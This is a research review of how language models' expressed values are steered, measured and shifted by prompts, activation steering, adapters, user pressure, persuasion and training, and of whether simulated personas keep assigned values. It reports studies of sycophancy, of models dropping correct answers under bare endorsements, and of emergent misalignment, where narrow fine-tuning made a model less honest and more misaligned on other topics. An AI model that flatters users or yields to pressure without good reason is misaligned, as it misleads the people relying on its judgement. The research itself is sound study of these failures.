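The researchers tested eight conditions with Llama 3.1 8B on 132 situations held out of training. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated the order of these ratings with the user's own order. GPT-4o rated the logic of each reply from 1 to 5.

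| Condition | Correlation with the user's order | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| User's demographic details | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with the full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering and prompt with selected values | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and prompt with selected values | 0.522 | 3.41 |

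Telling the model a user's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity made almost no difference. A prompt with selected values did better than one with the full profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute this to the prompt's focus on values relevant to the question and its contrast between high and low priorities. The contrast seems to matter most, because removing the list of lower priorities in a smaller test reduced the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile.

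On their own, steering and adapters had no clear advantage over a good prompt, and steering did slightly worse on both measures. But adding either method to the prompt helped a good deal, so they must do something that the prompt does not. Even the best combination was far from reproducing users' priorities exactly.

The loss of logic may be smaller than the GPT-4o judge's scores suggest. In a sample of the replies, the judge gave those from the adapters with the prompt an average of 3.41, compared with 3.97 for the original model. The 52 people who rated the same sample gave averages of 3.88 and 4.10. They did not rate any replies produced by steering, which had the lowest logic scores.

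A second group of 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values. On a six-point scale, they scored replies produced by the prompt with selected values 0.19 points higher on the target values than the original model's replies, a small difference for a reader to notice. Steering and adapters had larger effects on the automatic ratings, but the study did not include them, so it is unclear whether people would see those effects more easily.

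### Which values resist

How well the advice matched the user depended on which value the user ranked highest:

| User's highest value | No personal information | Full profile | Selected values | Adapters and selected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Resources | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Stimulation | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
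| Caring | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Protecting nature | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that self-enhancement values are the hardest to steer towards, and suggest that this is because models are prosocial and cautious by default. The results for the full-profile prompt support the conclusion: it improved the correlation by 0.08 for people who put dominance first and by 0.18 for those who put nature first. But adapters combined with the selected values helped the dominance group more, improving the correlation by 0.45, compared with 0.37 for the nature group. So with the strongest method, people who value dominance get a worse match mainly because the model starts further from their priorities.

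Replies that favoured personal values such as Dominance also got lower logic scores, down to 2.78 when Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined steering with the prompt. The gap was smaller with the prompt alone. They suspect that the judge partly penalised the values themselves.

Kim and colleagues found a different pattern of resistance when they used prompts to try to shift the values of ten models. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower. Security mostly moved down, because it was already high. Resistance therefore depends on both the value and the direction of change, and a test that only tries to increase each value would miss this.

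Breaking a value into parts sometimes made it easier to control. When Kim and colleagues told models to reject conformity, the value's intensity was still 4.7 on a scale from −10 to 10. It fell to −1.7 when they told models to reject its two components, following rules and avoiding upsetting others. An instruction to break rules may be clearer to models than one to reject conformity in general.

### Side effects around the circle

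Schwartz's circle gives a rough prediction of what else will change when someone steers a model towards one value. Suppose the ten values were evenly spaced around the circle, 36 degrees apart, and steering moved the model straight towards one of them. Each of the other values would then change in proportion to the cosine of its angle from the target. Raising Power by one point would have these effects:

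| Values | Angle from Power | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement, Security | 36° | +0.81 |
| Hedonism, Conformity | 72° | +0.31 |
| Stimulation, Tradition | 108° | −0.31 |
| Self-Direction, Benevolence | 144° | −0.81 |
| Universalism | 180° | −1 |

Real values are not evenly spaced, and a model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so the actual effects could differ a lot from these. But the signs are a useful guide to what to check.

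In the same simple geometric model, adding equal vectors for Power and Security would raise each value by 1.81 points, because each vector also raises the other value. Adding vectors for Power and Benevolence would raise each by only 0.19, because the vectors would nearly cancel. In the example of the promotion abroad, the values selected by the rule, Achievement and caring, lie on opposite sides of the circle. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that opposing values might partly cancel when their vectors or adapters are combined. Prompting has less of this problem, because a reply can recommend both taking the job and arranging care for the parent.

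Kim and colleagues observed similar effects with prompts that asked for several values at once. When the values were similar, models expressed them in roughly the requested balance, such as one strongly and the other weakly. With opposing values, models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. When a prompt set different targets for five values, a strong request for Universalism could lower Conformity even though the prompt asked for slightly more Conformity.

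In the study with human raters, the prompt with selected values did not change the average ratings of other values, whether or not those values were relevant to the situation. This is weak evidence against side effects, because ratings of the target values rose by only 0.19 points, and an increase in neighbouring values could have cancelled a decrease in opposing ones in the average.

Han and colleagues' method of removing overlap might make steering more selective. For example, a researcher could remove from a Power vector the part it shares with Achievement. But if the model represents the two values similarly, little of the Power vector might be left, just as the unprompted vectors lost most of their effect on the questionnaire.

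### Choosing the cheapest sufficient change

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, whose 106-model study compared default profiles with human values, propose using the cheapest method that changes a value enough. They rank the options by cost. A prompt comes first, followed by a request to reason step by step, then training on example responses or preference pairs, and finally further training on a large body of text. For each value, they measure

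shift = | score after the change − original score |

and choose the cheapest method whose shift reaches a threshold. They set the threshold by looking at how much national populations typically differ on one value, so that a change counts only if it is comparable with a difference between countries.

They tried this on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, for a total of 20 combinations of model and value. A prompt was enough for most of them. Changing Power required training in both models, as did changing Tradition in Llama. No method they tried changed Tradition enough in Qwen, so they assigned it to further training on a large body of text, without testing whether that would work.

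The results for Power are hard to interpret. A prompt moved Power in Qwen by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than enough for other values to count as changeable by prompt. The researchers assigned it to training anyway, because training moved it by 0.835. Elsewhere they describe Power as suitable for a prompt and report that a targeted prompt raised it from 0.44 to 0.85. Choosing the method with the largest effect is reasonable, but it can lead to training a model when a prompt would be enough.

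To check their recommendations, the researchers repeated the measurements on a separate dataset of safety-related questions. The effective method that needed the fewest resources matched the recommendation in 14 of the 20 cases. All 12 recommendations to use a prompt were correct, but neither of the two for step-by-step reasoning was, and only one of the five for training was. In five of the six mismatches, a prompt was enough. Always recommending a prompt would therefore have been right in 17 of the 20 cases, three more than the researchers' recommendations.

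The shift also does not measure direction, so a prompt that lowers Power by 0.3 would count as effective even if the researcher wanted to raise it. In four demonstrations with specific targets, such as raising Tradition or lowering Universalism, the researchers report that the other values stayed close to their original scores. That would be good selective control, but it also means the changes did not spread around the circle as they would in people.

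Whether training or added reasoning takes less compute depends on how often someone will use the model. The researchers estimate that producing an extra token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on a token takes about six. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training on a million tokens would take about as much compute as adding 500 tokens of reasoning to each of 6,000 answers. A simulation with thousands of agents could quickly pass that number of answers, and training would then take less compute than asking every agent to reason.

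## Shifts caused by pressure, persuasion and unrelated training

A user who dislikes a model's advice may reply that every expert disagrees or that there is no time for discussion. Training meant only to teach a model to follow instructions can also change its answers to questions about values. The model has no good reason to change its priorities in either case.

### What counts as manipulation

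Manipulation here means changing a model's expressed values without giving it a good reason to change them. Suppose a model advises a user to let her elderly father go on living alone, which puts Self-Direction above Security. If she adds that he has left the gas on twice this month, the model should give Security more weight, because this fact is relevant. If she says that safety comes first in her family and asks for advice on that basis, the model can follow her stated wishes. But if she only repeats that everyone she knows finds the advice heartless, and the model then recommends a care home, she has manipulated it, whether or not she meant to.

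Pressure is not always easy to distinguish from a good reason to change an answer. Other people's opinions can be evidence, especially if they are experts, and a false report of an emergency looks like a good reason. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the facts of a case fixed and changing only who asks, how insistently, or whose support the user claims.

### Urgent choices

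Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of pressure using the same value conflicts they had used to compare questionnaire answers with advice. In a message styled as a commander's urgent update, they told the model that any delay would cause "total systemic failure", that it was the sole authority, and that it had to choose immediately between two values without compromise. They then compared each value's relative priority under pressure with its priority in the neutral conflicts.

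| Value | Mean change under pressure | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Security | +0.58 | 10 of 10 |
| Achievement | +0.39 | 9 of 10 |
| Conformity | +0.33 | 8 of 10 |
| Stimulation | −0.32 | 9 of 10 |
| Hedonism | −0.47 | 10 of 10 |
| Tradition | −0.54 | 9 of 10 |

Security shifted in the same direction in all the models, by amounts ranging from 0.07 in GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.29 in Qwen3-Max.

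It is debatable whether this is manipulation. In a real emergency, putting safety above pleasure is sensible, and the models had no way to check the commander's claim. The prompt also changed several things at once. It banned compromises, which the neutral conflicts allowed, and that ban might change the scores even without any urgency.

A follow-up with Qwen3-Max supports this suspicion. The mildest prompt said that time was limited and discouraged compromise, but mentioned no catastrophe. The resulting shifts still correlated at 0.74 with those from the standard prompt and at 0.85 with those from an even more alarming one. This suggests that the pattern of the shifts does not depend on threats of disaster, though the correlations do not measure the size of the shifts. All three prompts asked for a choice between two options, and testing a calm prompt with the same demand would show how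 much that demand alone contributes.

Instruction training may also affect how models respond to pressure. Under pressure, Hedonism rose by 0.30 and Power by 2.97 in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, while in the instruction-trained version Hedonism fell by 0.96 and Power rose by 0.77. This comparison covers one pair of models, so other families may differ.

### Criticism on request

Zhang and colleagues also told the models that some critics think prioritising a given value can cause harm, and asked them to assess this criticism and discuss the value's downsides. GPT-4o rated each reply's attitude to the value from −2 (rejects it) to +2 (defends it). Stimulation, Hedonism, Achievement, Power, Conformity and Tradition got negative ratings in all ten models. Self-Direction averaged +0.57 and Universalism +0.79, and neither was negative in any model. Security and Benevolence were each rated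 zero or higher in five models. The researchers describe these last four values as comparatively protected.

The same ratings could come from a habit of adding an affirming sentence to criticism. Under the scoring instructions, a text can get +1 if it admits some risks but affirms the value overall, so a model could list every drawback of tolerance, add that tolerance remains essential, and get a positive rating. It might add such a sentence for values that most writers praise and leave it out for Power, which the judge's definition describes partly as "control or dominance over people". The researchers tried only one wording of the request for criticism.

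Other results from the same study suggest that the models don't strongly protect these values. When the models played roles that opposed Universalism, its centred score fell from an average of +1.90 to −0.82. Self-Direction lost priority under pressure in seven of the ten models. A model that defends a value in an essay can evidently still argue or choose against it.

The base version of Qwen2.5-32B also defended Self-Direction and Universalism, so the pattern is not only a habit of assistant models. Its rating for Universalism was weaker, however, at +0.15 compared with +0.58 after instruction training. Researchers could test whether phrasing explains the pattern by deleting the closing affirmations and rating the texts again, or by checking whether writing the criticism changes the advice a model gives next.

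### Support and mirroring in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined how a model responds to the values people express in ordinary use. The researchers analysed 308,210 conversations that called for subjective judgement, all from one week in February 2025 and mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect privacy, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the conversations and label the values the user and the assistant expressed, as well as how the assistant responded to the user's values. The model was therefore mostly labelling its own replies, and may have identified helpfulness as a value too often. The researchers also counted how often the same value appeared on both sides of a conversation, which they call mirroring.

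| Response to the user's values | Share of conversations | How often a value was mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 20.1% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 20.1% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 0% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 15.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 1.2% |

In the remaining conversations, the labelling model found no user values. Where it found some, Claude supported them about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about 8 percent. Strong resistance was most common when users valued things like rule-breaking or moral nihilism, often while trying to get harmful content.

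Mirroring is weak evidence of manipulation. Claude mirrors the value of professionalism when a user asks for a professional cover letter and it writes one, but it has only done what the user wanted. The study did not record whether the user or Claude expressed a value first, and it had no conversations in which users made the same request without expressing the value. The labelling model also tended to report strong support when users had only asked for persuasive text, such as a social media post.

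Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, compared three newer models while controlling for the task, the topic and the user's values. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations, and Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24. Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and furthest towards rigour in English and Russian, so the same business plan might get a kinder review in Hindi than in Russian. Different conversational norms may explain some of this difference.

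### Taking the user's side

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a model to look for sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The model found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back against Claude and 9 percent when they did not.

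Users pushed back in 21 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with 15 percent in other areas. This explains little of the difference in sycophancy between topics, because at the reported rates, six percentage points more pushback would raise sycophancy by only about half a percentage point. Hearing only one side of a quarrel may matter more. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong when it had only the user's account.

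Anthropic then trained Claude on invented relationship scenarios that included the kinds of pushback it had found. To test the next models, it had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training also changed, so the scenarios may not explain the whole reduction.

A stricter test gives a model both sides of the same quarrel. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster not to be at fault, and paired each with a version told by the other party. The model had to say only whether the narrator was at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both narrators in 82.3 percent of pairs through the programming interface, but in 43 percent through the consumer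 chat service. Most research uses programming interfaces, so its results may not describe what the public gets. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on this test, they would overstate sycophancy, but across the study's four models and four measures of sycophancy, the consumer services were generally more sycophantic.

A model that clears both sides of a dispute does not always contradict itself. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. Perhaps neither did anything terrible, but the model had no option to give that verdict. The way researchers ask for a verdict also affects the answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models' verdicts mostly stayed the same after superficial edits to a story. They changed much more with the narrator's point of view, and changes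 in how the models had to give their judgement caused the most reversals.

The both-sides test comes from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark that also checks whether replies validate the user's feelings, avoid blunt guidance or accept the user's view of the situation. *FIGS* (2026) objects that these other measures count warmth as sycophancy, though a model can sympathise with an angry user and still say that the user was wrong. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed these measures, but most failed a separate test of whether they validated the user appropriately.

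### Endorsements and arguments

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, isolated one kind of bad reason. They told nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without saying why. Each question had two options and a benchmark answer. They compared how often models corrected a wrong answer when the endorsement favoured the right one, and how often they abandoned a right answer when it favoured the wrong one:

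compliance asymmetry = share of wrong answers corrected ÷ share of right answers abandoned

On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2 percent of their wrong answers and abandoned 31.8 percent of their right ones, with an average asymmetry of 1.58. On moral questions, they corrected 36.8 percent and abandoned 37.1 percent, with an average asymmetry of 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure regardless of its direction.

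That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral benchmark only 50.3 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. If a model's moral answers are unrelated to the benchmark, its "right" and "wrong" answers are two arbitrary groups, and it should abandon both equally often under pressure. So the ratio would be about 1 even if the model had firm moral views that the benchmark fails to capture.

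A bare endorsement reversed more than a third of the moral answers on average. GPT-4o changed 13.1 percent of its benchmark-matching answers, and GPT-4o mini changed 68.2 percent. Telling the models to judge independently of other people's views reduced harmful and helpful changes by almost the same amount.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested longer attempts at persuasion, in which one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's position on a moral dilemma or a safety question. The persuading model could argue however it liked in some conversations and had to use one technique in others, such as giving relevant information or citing the support of high-status people ("elite cues"). The table shows how often the other model's stated position changed.

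| Model | Open debate | Information | Elite cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 42.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 15.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 24.4% |

Relevant facts are usually a better reason to change one's mind than the opinions of prominent people. A model that distinguished the two should shift much more in the information column, but only Claude came close to this. The comparison is imperfect because a persuader who cites prominent people can also include their arguments. The figures also combine moral dilemmas with requests that one model accepted and the other refused, so some changes are about whether to help rather than what is right. Some changes may also be random, since models can change their answers when asked again.

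Reading can have a similar effect even when no one is trying to persuade the model. Geng and colleagues gave models up to 80,000 words of political or historical writing and asked them the same political questions before and after. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent, generally towards the politics of the text. In a smaller test with Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, hiding the 200 sentences most relevant to the questions did not consistently reduce the change. The models may have absorbed the general outlook of a text instead of weighing its arguments, although a whole book probably still contains other relevant passages.

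Persuasion also affected what the models did. When Geng and colleagues had them choose actions or software tools that implied a position, GPT-5's choices changed in 40 to 44 percent of cases, whatever the persuasion technique. Its stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while its actions kept changing as the conversation continued. Persuasion may have less effect on work unrelated to the disputed subject. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano did web research after an attempt to persuade it, and its behaviour was similar on most measures whether or not the attempt had succeeded.

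### What ordinary training data teaches

A new conversation removes the effect of a persuasive user, but changes made in training remain. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through instruction training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as stopping immigration. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, opposed or neutral. These stances are closer to opinions than to Schwartz's values.

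Instruction training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example replies. Bhatia and colleagues compared two popular datasets used for this step. WildChat contains real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral reply on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9 percent of training. Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15. The models had picked up the stances in the data: 72.3 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

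The next stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of better and worse replies. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it usually changes stances little or not at all, because both replies in a typical pair express much the same stance and differ mainly in style. But in some of their own results, with a popular preference dataset and a method called SimPO, support rose by 0.27 on climate change and 0.18 on immigration. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 they treat as a real effect of Alpaca.

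The size of the shift depends on the training method as well as the data. The researchers wrote pairs of replies with opposite stances and marked the supportive reply as better. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 0.53, while SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because it penalises the model for departing from what it learned in the first stage of training.

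Preference data can also affect how a model treats users, even if it doesn't change the model's stance on immigration. *ELEPHANT* reports that preference datasets implicitly reward sycophantic replies.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned replies to other questions rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Training on one subject can therefore make a model less honest about others, so anyone who trains a model for a narrow task should retest it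 on unrelated subjects.

Narrow training misaligns a model's answers to some questions more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before the training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also changed activations in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. This suggests that the model makes a more general change that carries over to other prompts, rather than learning a separate rule for the narrow task. The researchers also varied the learning schedule to look for a version that learned the narrow task equally well with less general harm, but found no strong example.

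The changed model may still represent honesty much as it did before. In the activation-steering study, adding an honesty direction from the original Llama model to the misaligned one raised its honesty score to between 74.6 and 79.4 percent, depending on the steering method. This was higher than the score before the financial training. But between 20.8 and 24.2 percent of replies to other questions were still misaligned, so the training must also have changed something that steering towards honesty does not correct.

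## Whether simulated individuals keep the values assigned to them

Agents in a simulated society spend much of their time arguing with one another. If their values changed as easily as the positions in the persuasion experiments, a varied population could soon become uniform. But an agent can only lose values it expressed at the start, so researchers need to check its values then as well as at the end.

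Simulated individuals are models given a persona and used in place of people. Value faithfulness means that each one expresses its assigned values at the start, and value drift is any later change in the values it expresses. For example, a researcher might create ten simulated individuals, assigning five to put security first and five to put freedom first. If nine of the ten put security first from the beginning and never change, there is no drift, but four individuals have the wrong values and the population is badly skewed. If one individual from each group instead takes on the other group's values, the population has the right mix, but two individuals have the wrong values.

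### Twelve hundred personas in conversation

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built 1,238 personas from respondents to the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They classified each persona as traditional, balanced or secular-rational on one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and as survival-oriented, balanced or self-expression-oriented on the other, based on the respondent's answers to the questions used for the map. Each persona also had a 100-word biography based on the respondent's demographic details, and a randomly chosen speaking style.

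GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma 4 E4B played these personas. The study covers 3,895 conversations on 15 topics, such as water limits for farmers, remote work and the retirement age. Each persona averaged about six conversations, with partners from other cultural backgrounds and on topics suited to its occupation. After each conversation, a model summarised it, including any effect on the persona's values, and added the summary to the persona's memory.

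A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then rated each persona on both axes, once for its first two conversations and once for its whole history. Under the strict standard, a persona assigned to one end of an axis had to lean clearly toward that end. The lenient standard also accepted a balanced rating.

| Model | Strict faithfulness | Lenient faithfulness | Strict drift | Lenient drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
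| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The faithfulness scores are less poor than they look if a persona had to match on both axes. A model that matched on each axis two-thirds of the time, independently, would match on both only 44 percent of the time.

Drift is probably higher than the table suggests. The first two conversations make up about a third of the whole history, and the judge gave both ratings in a single response, so one could influence the other. The prompt for every turn also restated the persona and included a reminder that values are "deeply ingrained" and take time to change. Mixtral's fictional characters had no such reminder, and they converged on the model's default profile in long conversations.

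### How stable agents can distort a population

The mix of profiles changed much more than the drift figures would suggest:

| Profile | Assigned | GPT-4o, final | Gemini, final | Gemma, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced on both axes | 19.8% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented | 10.3% | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

The most common shift was from traditional and balanced to traditional and survival-oriented, which between 12.8 and 21.2 percent of all personas made, depending on the model. Some rare combinations, such as secular-rational and survival-oriented, also became more common, so the personas did not all converge on one profile.

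Atif and colleagues write that repeated interactions distort the population, but judging by their drift figures, most of the distortion was there from the start. They measure drift by comparing an agent with its own early conversations, so an agent that starts with the wrong values and keeps them counts as stable. With Gemma, the traditional and survival-oriented group grew by 28.9 percentage points while only 6.4 percent of personas drifted, so most of the newcomers to that group must already have expressed survival values in their first two conversations.

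Moderate personas seem to be the hardest to simulate faithfully. Accepting balanced ratings as faithful raised faithfulness by only 3 to 8 points, so few failures were personas that should have leaned one way but came across as moderate. In a regression on all the personas, those assigned to either end of an axis were also more likely to be faithful, apparently compared with balanced ones. This resembles the neutrality gap in models' colour choices.

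### What a judge can learn from two conversations

These results depend on the assumption that a judge can tell from two conversations how a person would answer the World Values Survey. Atif and colleagues did not test this assumption on people, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

The judge had little text from which to assess each persona. Replies were limited to 30 words, and conversations averaged 9.6 turns split between two speakers, so two conversations contained, on average, fewer than 300 words from each persona.

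The conversations also covered different topics from the survey. Most were about work, money or farming, rather than subjects such as happiness and trust. The judge's instructions described survival values as a concern with economic and physical security, stability and avoiding risk. A farmer whose survey answers are moderate will still talk about his livelihood if someone proposes to limit his water. Some of the apparent shift towards survival values may therefore come from the topics.

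*Value Portrait*, a 2025 benchmark, treats people's questionnaire scores as the reference because observed behaviour also reflects social expectations. Even with far more material than Atif and colleagues' judge had, a model may not be able to infer a person's values accurately from conversation. In *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people chatted with a Claude-based companion, typically in eight to ten sessions, and a model then used the chat logs to fill in a 57-item values questionnaire for each person. When participants compared the resulting chart with one based on their own answers, without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred their own. This result doesn't show how large the model's errors were.

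Two people also rated 40 of the simulated conversations. Their agreement with Gemini 3 Flash was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement with GPT-5.2, the other candidate for judge, was 0.10. Gemini agreed much more with one of the two people (0.67) than with the other (0.35). Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate.

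A fair test would have survey respondents hold the same conversations and ask the judge to place them on the two axes. If the judge placed only 45 percent of the respondents correctly, GPT-4o's 44 percent would be about as good as the score for real people.

### Biographies, speaking styles and instructions

The judge's limits cannot fully explain why it missed profiles in the main simulation, because it recognised many more when Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details. This second simulation used 82 personas defined by their values alone. Strict faithfulness rose to 71 percent for GPT-4o and 68.3 percent for Gemini, but only to 39 percent for Gemma. With so few personas, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so Gemma may not have improved at all. Drift was slightly higher than in the main simulation, a difference equivalent to one or two personas.

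The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini are too large to be chance, but they may be partly due to which personas the researchers chose. The researchers spread the 82 personas evenly over the nine combinations of values, so about 11 percent were balanced on both axes, compared with 19.8 percent of the full sample. Moderate personas fail more often, so the smaller sample was easier. Running the same 82 personas with their biographies would show how much the biographies matter.

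Biographical details could well interfere with assigned values, because models infer too much from facts about a person. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that people's political views explain about 10 percent of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in models' simulated answers. A model that also infers too much from age and religion might portray an elderly Catholic as traditional even if the prompt calls her secular.

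The instructions for each turn may also have lowered faithfulness. Before replying, an agent had to infer its partner's values, assess how compelling the partner's position was, and consider whether it wanted the partner to adopt the agent's values. This could encourage agents to argue in their partners' terms. For example, a traditional grandmother trying to persuade a secular engineer might cite research instead of scripture. She would still be in character, but the judge might rate her as secular-rational.

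Atif and colleagues did not run the conversations without these instructions, so the instructions' effect is unknown. Some indirect evidence that a task can interfere with a persona comes from Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who found that models playing characters initially followed general instructions less well than the same models without a persona. In interviews about the character, this gap closed as the models kept to the character less.

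Speaking style clearly affected faithfulness. The odds of being unfaithful were 5.0 times as high for GPT-4o's persuasive agents as for the comparison group, and about 3.3 times as high for Gemini's and Gemma's. If half of the comparison group were unfaithful, odds five times as high would mean that five in six persuasive agents were unfaithful. The researchers assigned the styles at random, so style probably caused the difference. They suggest that an instruction to persuade makes a model fall back on generic arguments it learned in training.

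However, the agents in the persuasive group were also unreceptive to other views. The comparison group appears to be agents who were both persuasive and receptive, since only that style has no odds ratio of its own. With GPT-4o and Gemini, agents who were neither persuasive nor receptive also failed more often. The styles that failed more often share low receptiveness, which the researchers defined as demanding evidence and logical consistency. That demand could itself make a traditional persona sound secular-rational, so the wish to persuade may not be the main problem.

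### Richer profiles

Atif and colleagues' prompts stated a persona's values in a few words next to a much longer biography. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) described values in far more detail in *ExpertIVS*. They used 14 prompts, called "sociological experts", to have Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise a survey respondent's data. One prompt covers the respondent's demographic details, and each of the others covers the respondent's answers on one subject, such as religion, migration or corruption. Together, the summaries form the persona.

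The researchers built expert profiles of 480 respondents from 12 countries and had a model fill in the survey as each of them. Its answers fell in the same range as the respondent's 90.8 percent of the time. This mostly tests reading, because the profile summarised those same answers. When they removed the summary of one subject and had the model infer the missing answers from the rest, the match fell to 57.4 percent. A simpler profile that listed the respondent's answers as statements scored 52.1 percent. The expert profiles beat it by 13.7 points in Britain and 11.1 in the United States, but by only 0.1 in Egypt and 1.0 in Kenya.

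Removing the demographic summary hardly changed accuracy on subjects the profile covered, which went from 90.8 to 90.5 percent. On subjects the profile left out, accuracy fell from 57.4 to 54.8 percent. So demographic facts help a model guess values that the profile omits, but add almost nothing when the profile describes them fully. This is compatible with Atif and colleagues' result, since a brief statement of someone's values leaves the model a lot to guess.

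Wang, Ren and colleagues also put eight personas and the same model without a persona through 40 rounds of debate. Two judge models scored how well each agent's statements fitted its profile. The expert profiles averaged 92.1 in debates on whether to accept newcomers and 84.4 on a second topic. The next-best method, which turns survey answers into a life story, scored 88.3 and 77.2. Judging whether statements fit a given profile is easier than placing a speaker on an axis, so these scores do not show that richer profiles would solve the problem Atif and colleagues found.

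Each score also covers a whole debate, so it cannot show drift within the debate. The agents' own ratings of the proposal after each round are more informative about this. The native-born American and Russian personas stayed below 50 out of 100 on accepting newcomers throughout, even though the model without a persona was always the most welcoming participant. This suggests that personas keep their assigned values well, but the evidence covers only a few personas on one topic.

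### Differences of degree

The gap between questionnaires and behaviour also affects how strongly agents show an assigned trait. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) tested this with cognitive reflection, the tendency to question one's first answer. For example, when asked how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long, many people say 27 cubic feet, although a hole contains no dirt.

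They gave each persona a level of reflection from 0 to 4, along with demographic details and personality scores. Four models played 471 personas in seven runs, and the researchers compared the results with those of 473 adults. On questionnaires about personality and enjoyment of thinking, the assigned scores explained 74 to 96 percent of the variation in the models' answers.

The reflection tests went much worse. In all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every agent answered every question correctly, including agents assigned the lowest level. On one of the two tests, Claude Sonnet 5's average score was close to people's, and its agents gave the tempting wrong answer as often as people did, 33.3 percent of the time. But only 20 percent of its agents scored 2 or 3 out of 4, compared with 73 percent of people. About half got everything right, and most of the others scored 0 or 1. Its scores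 varied more than people's, with few in the middle, much as Atif and colleagues' simulation lacked moderate profiles.

Claude Sonnet 5 stopped making most of its tempting errors when it had to answer without reasoning first. This may be because a model that would normally answer correctly has to work out which mistake its character would make.

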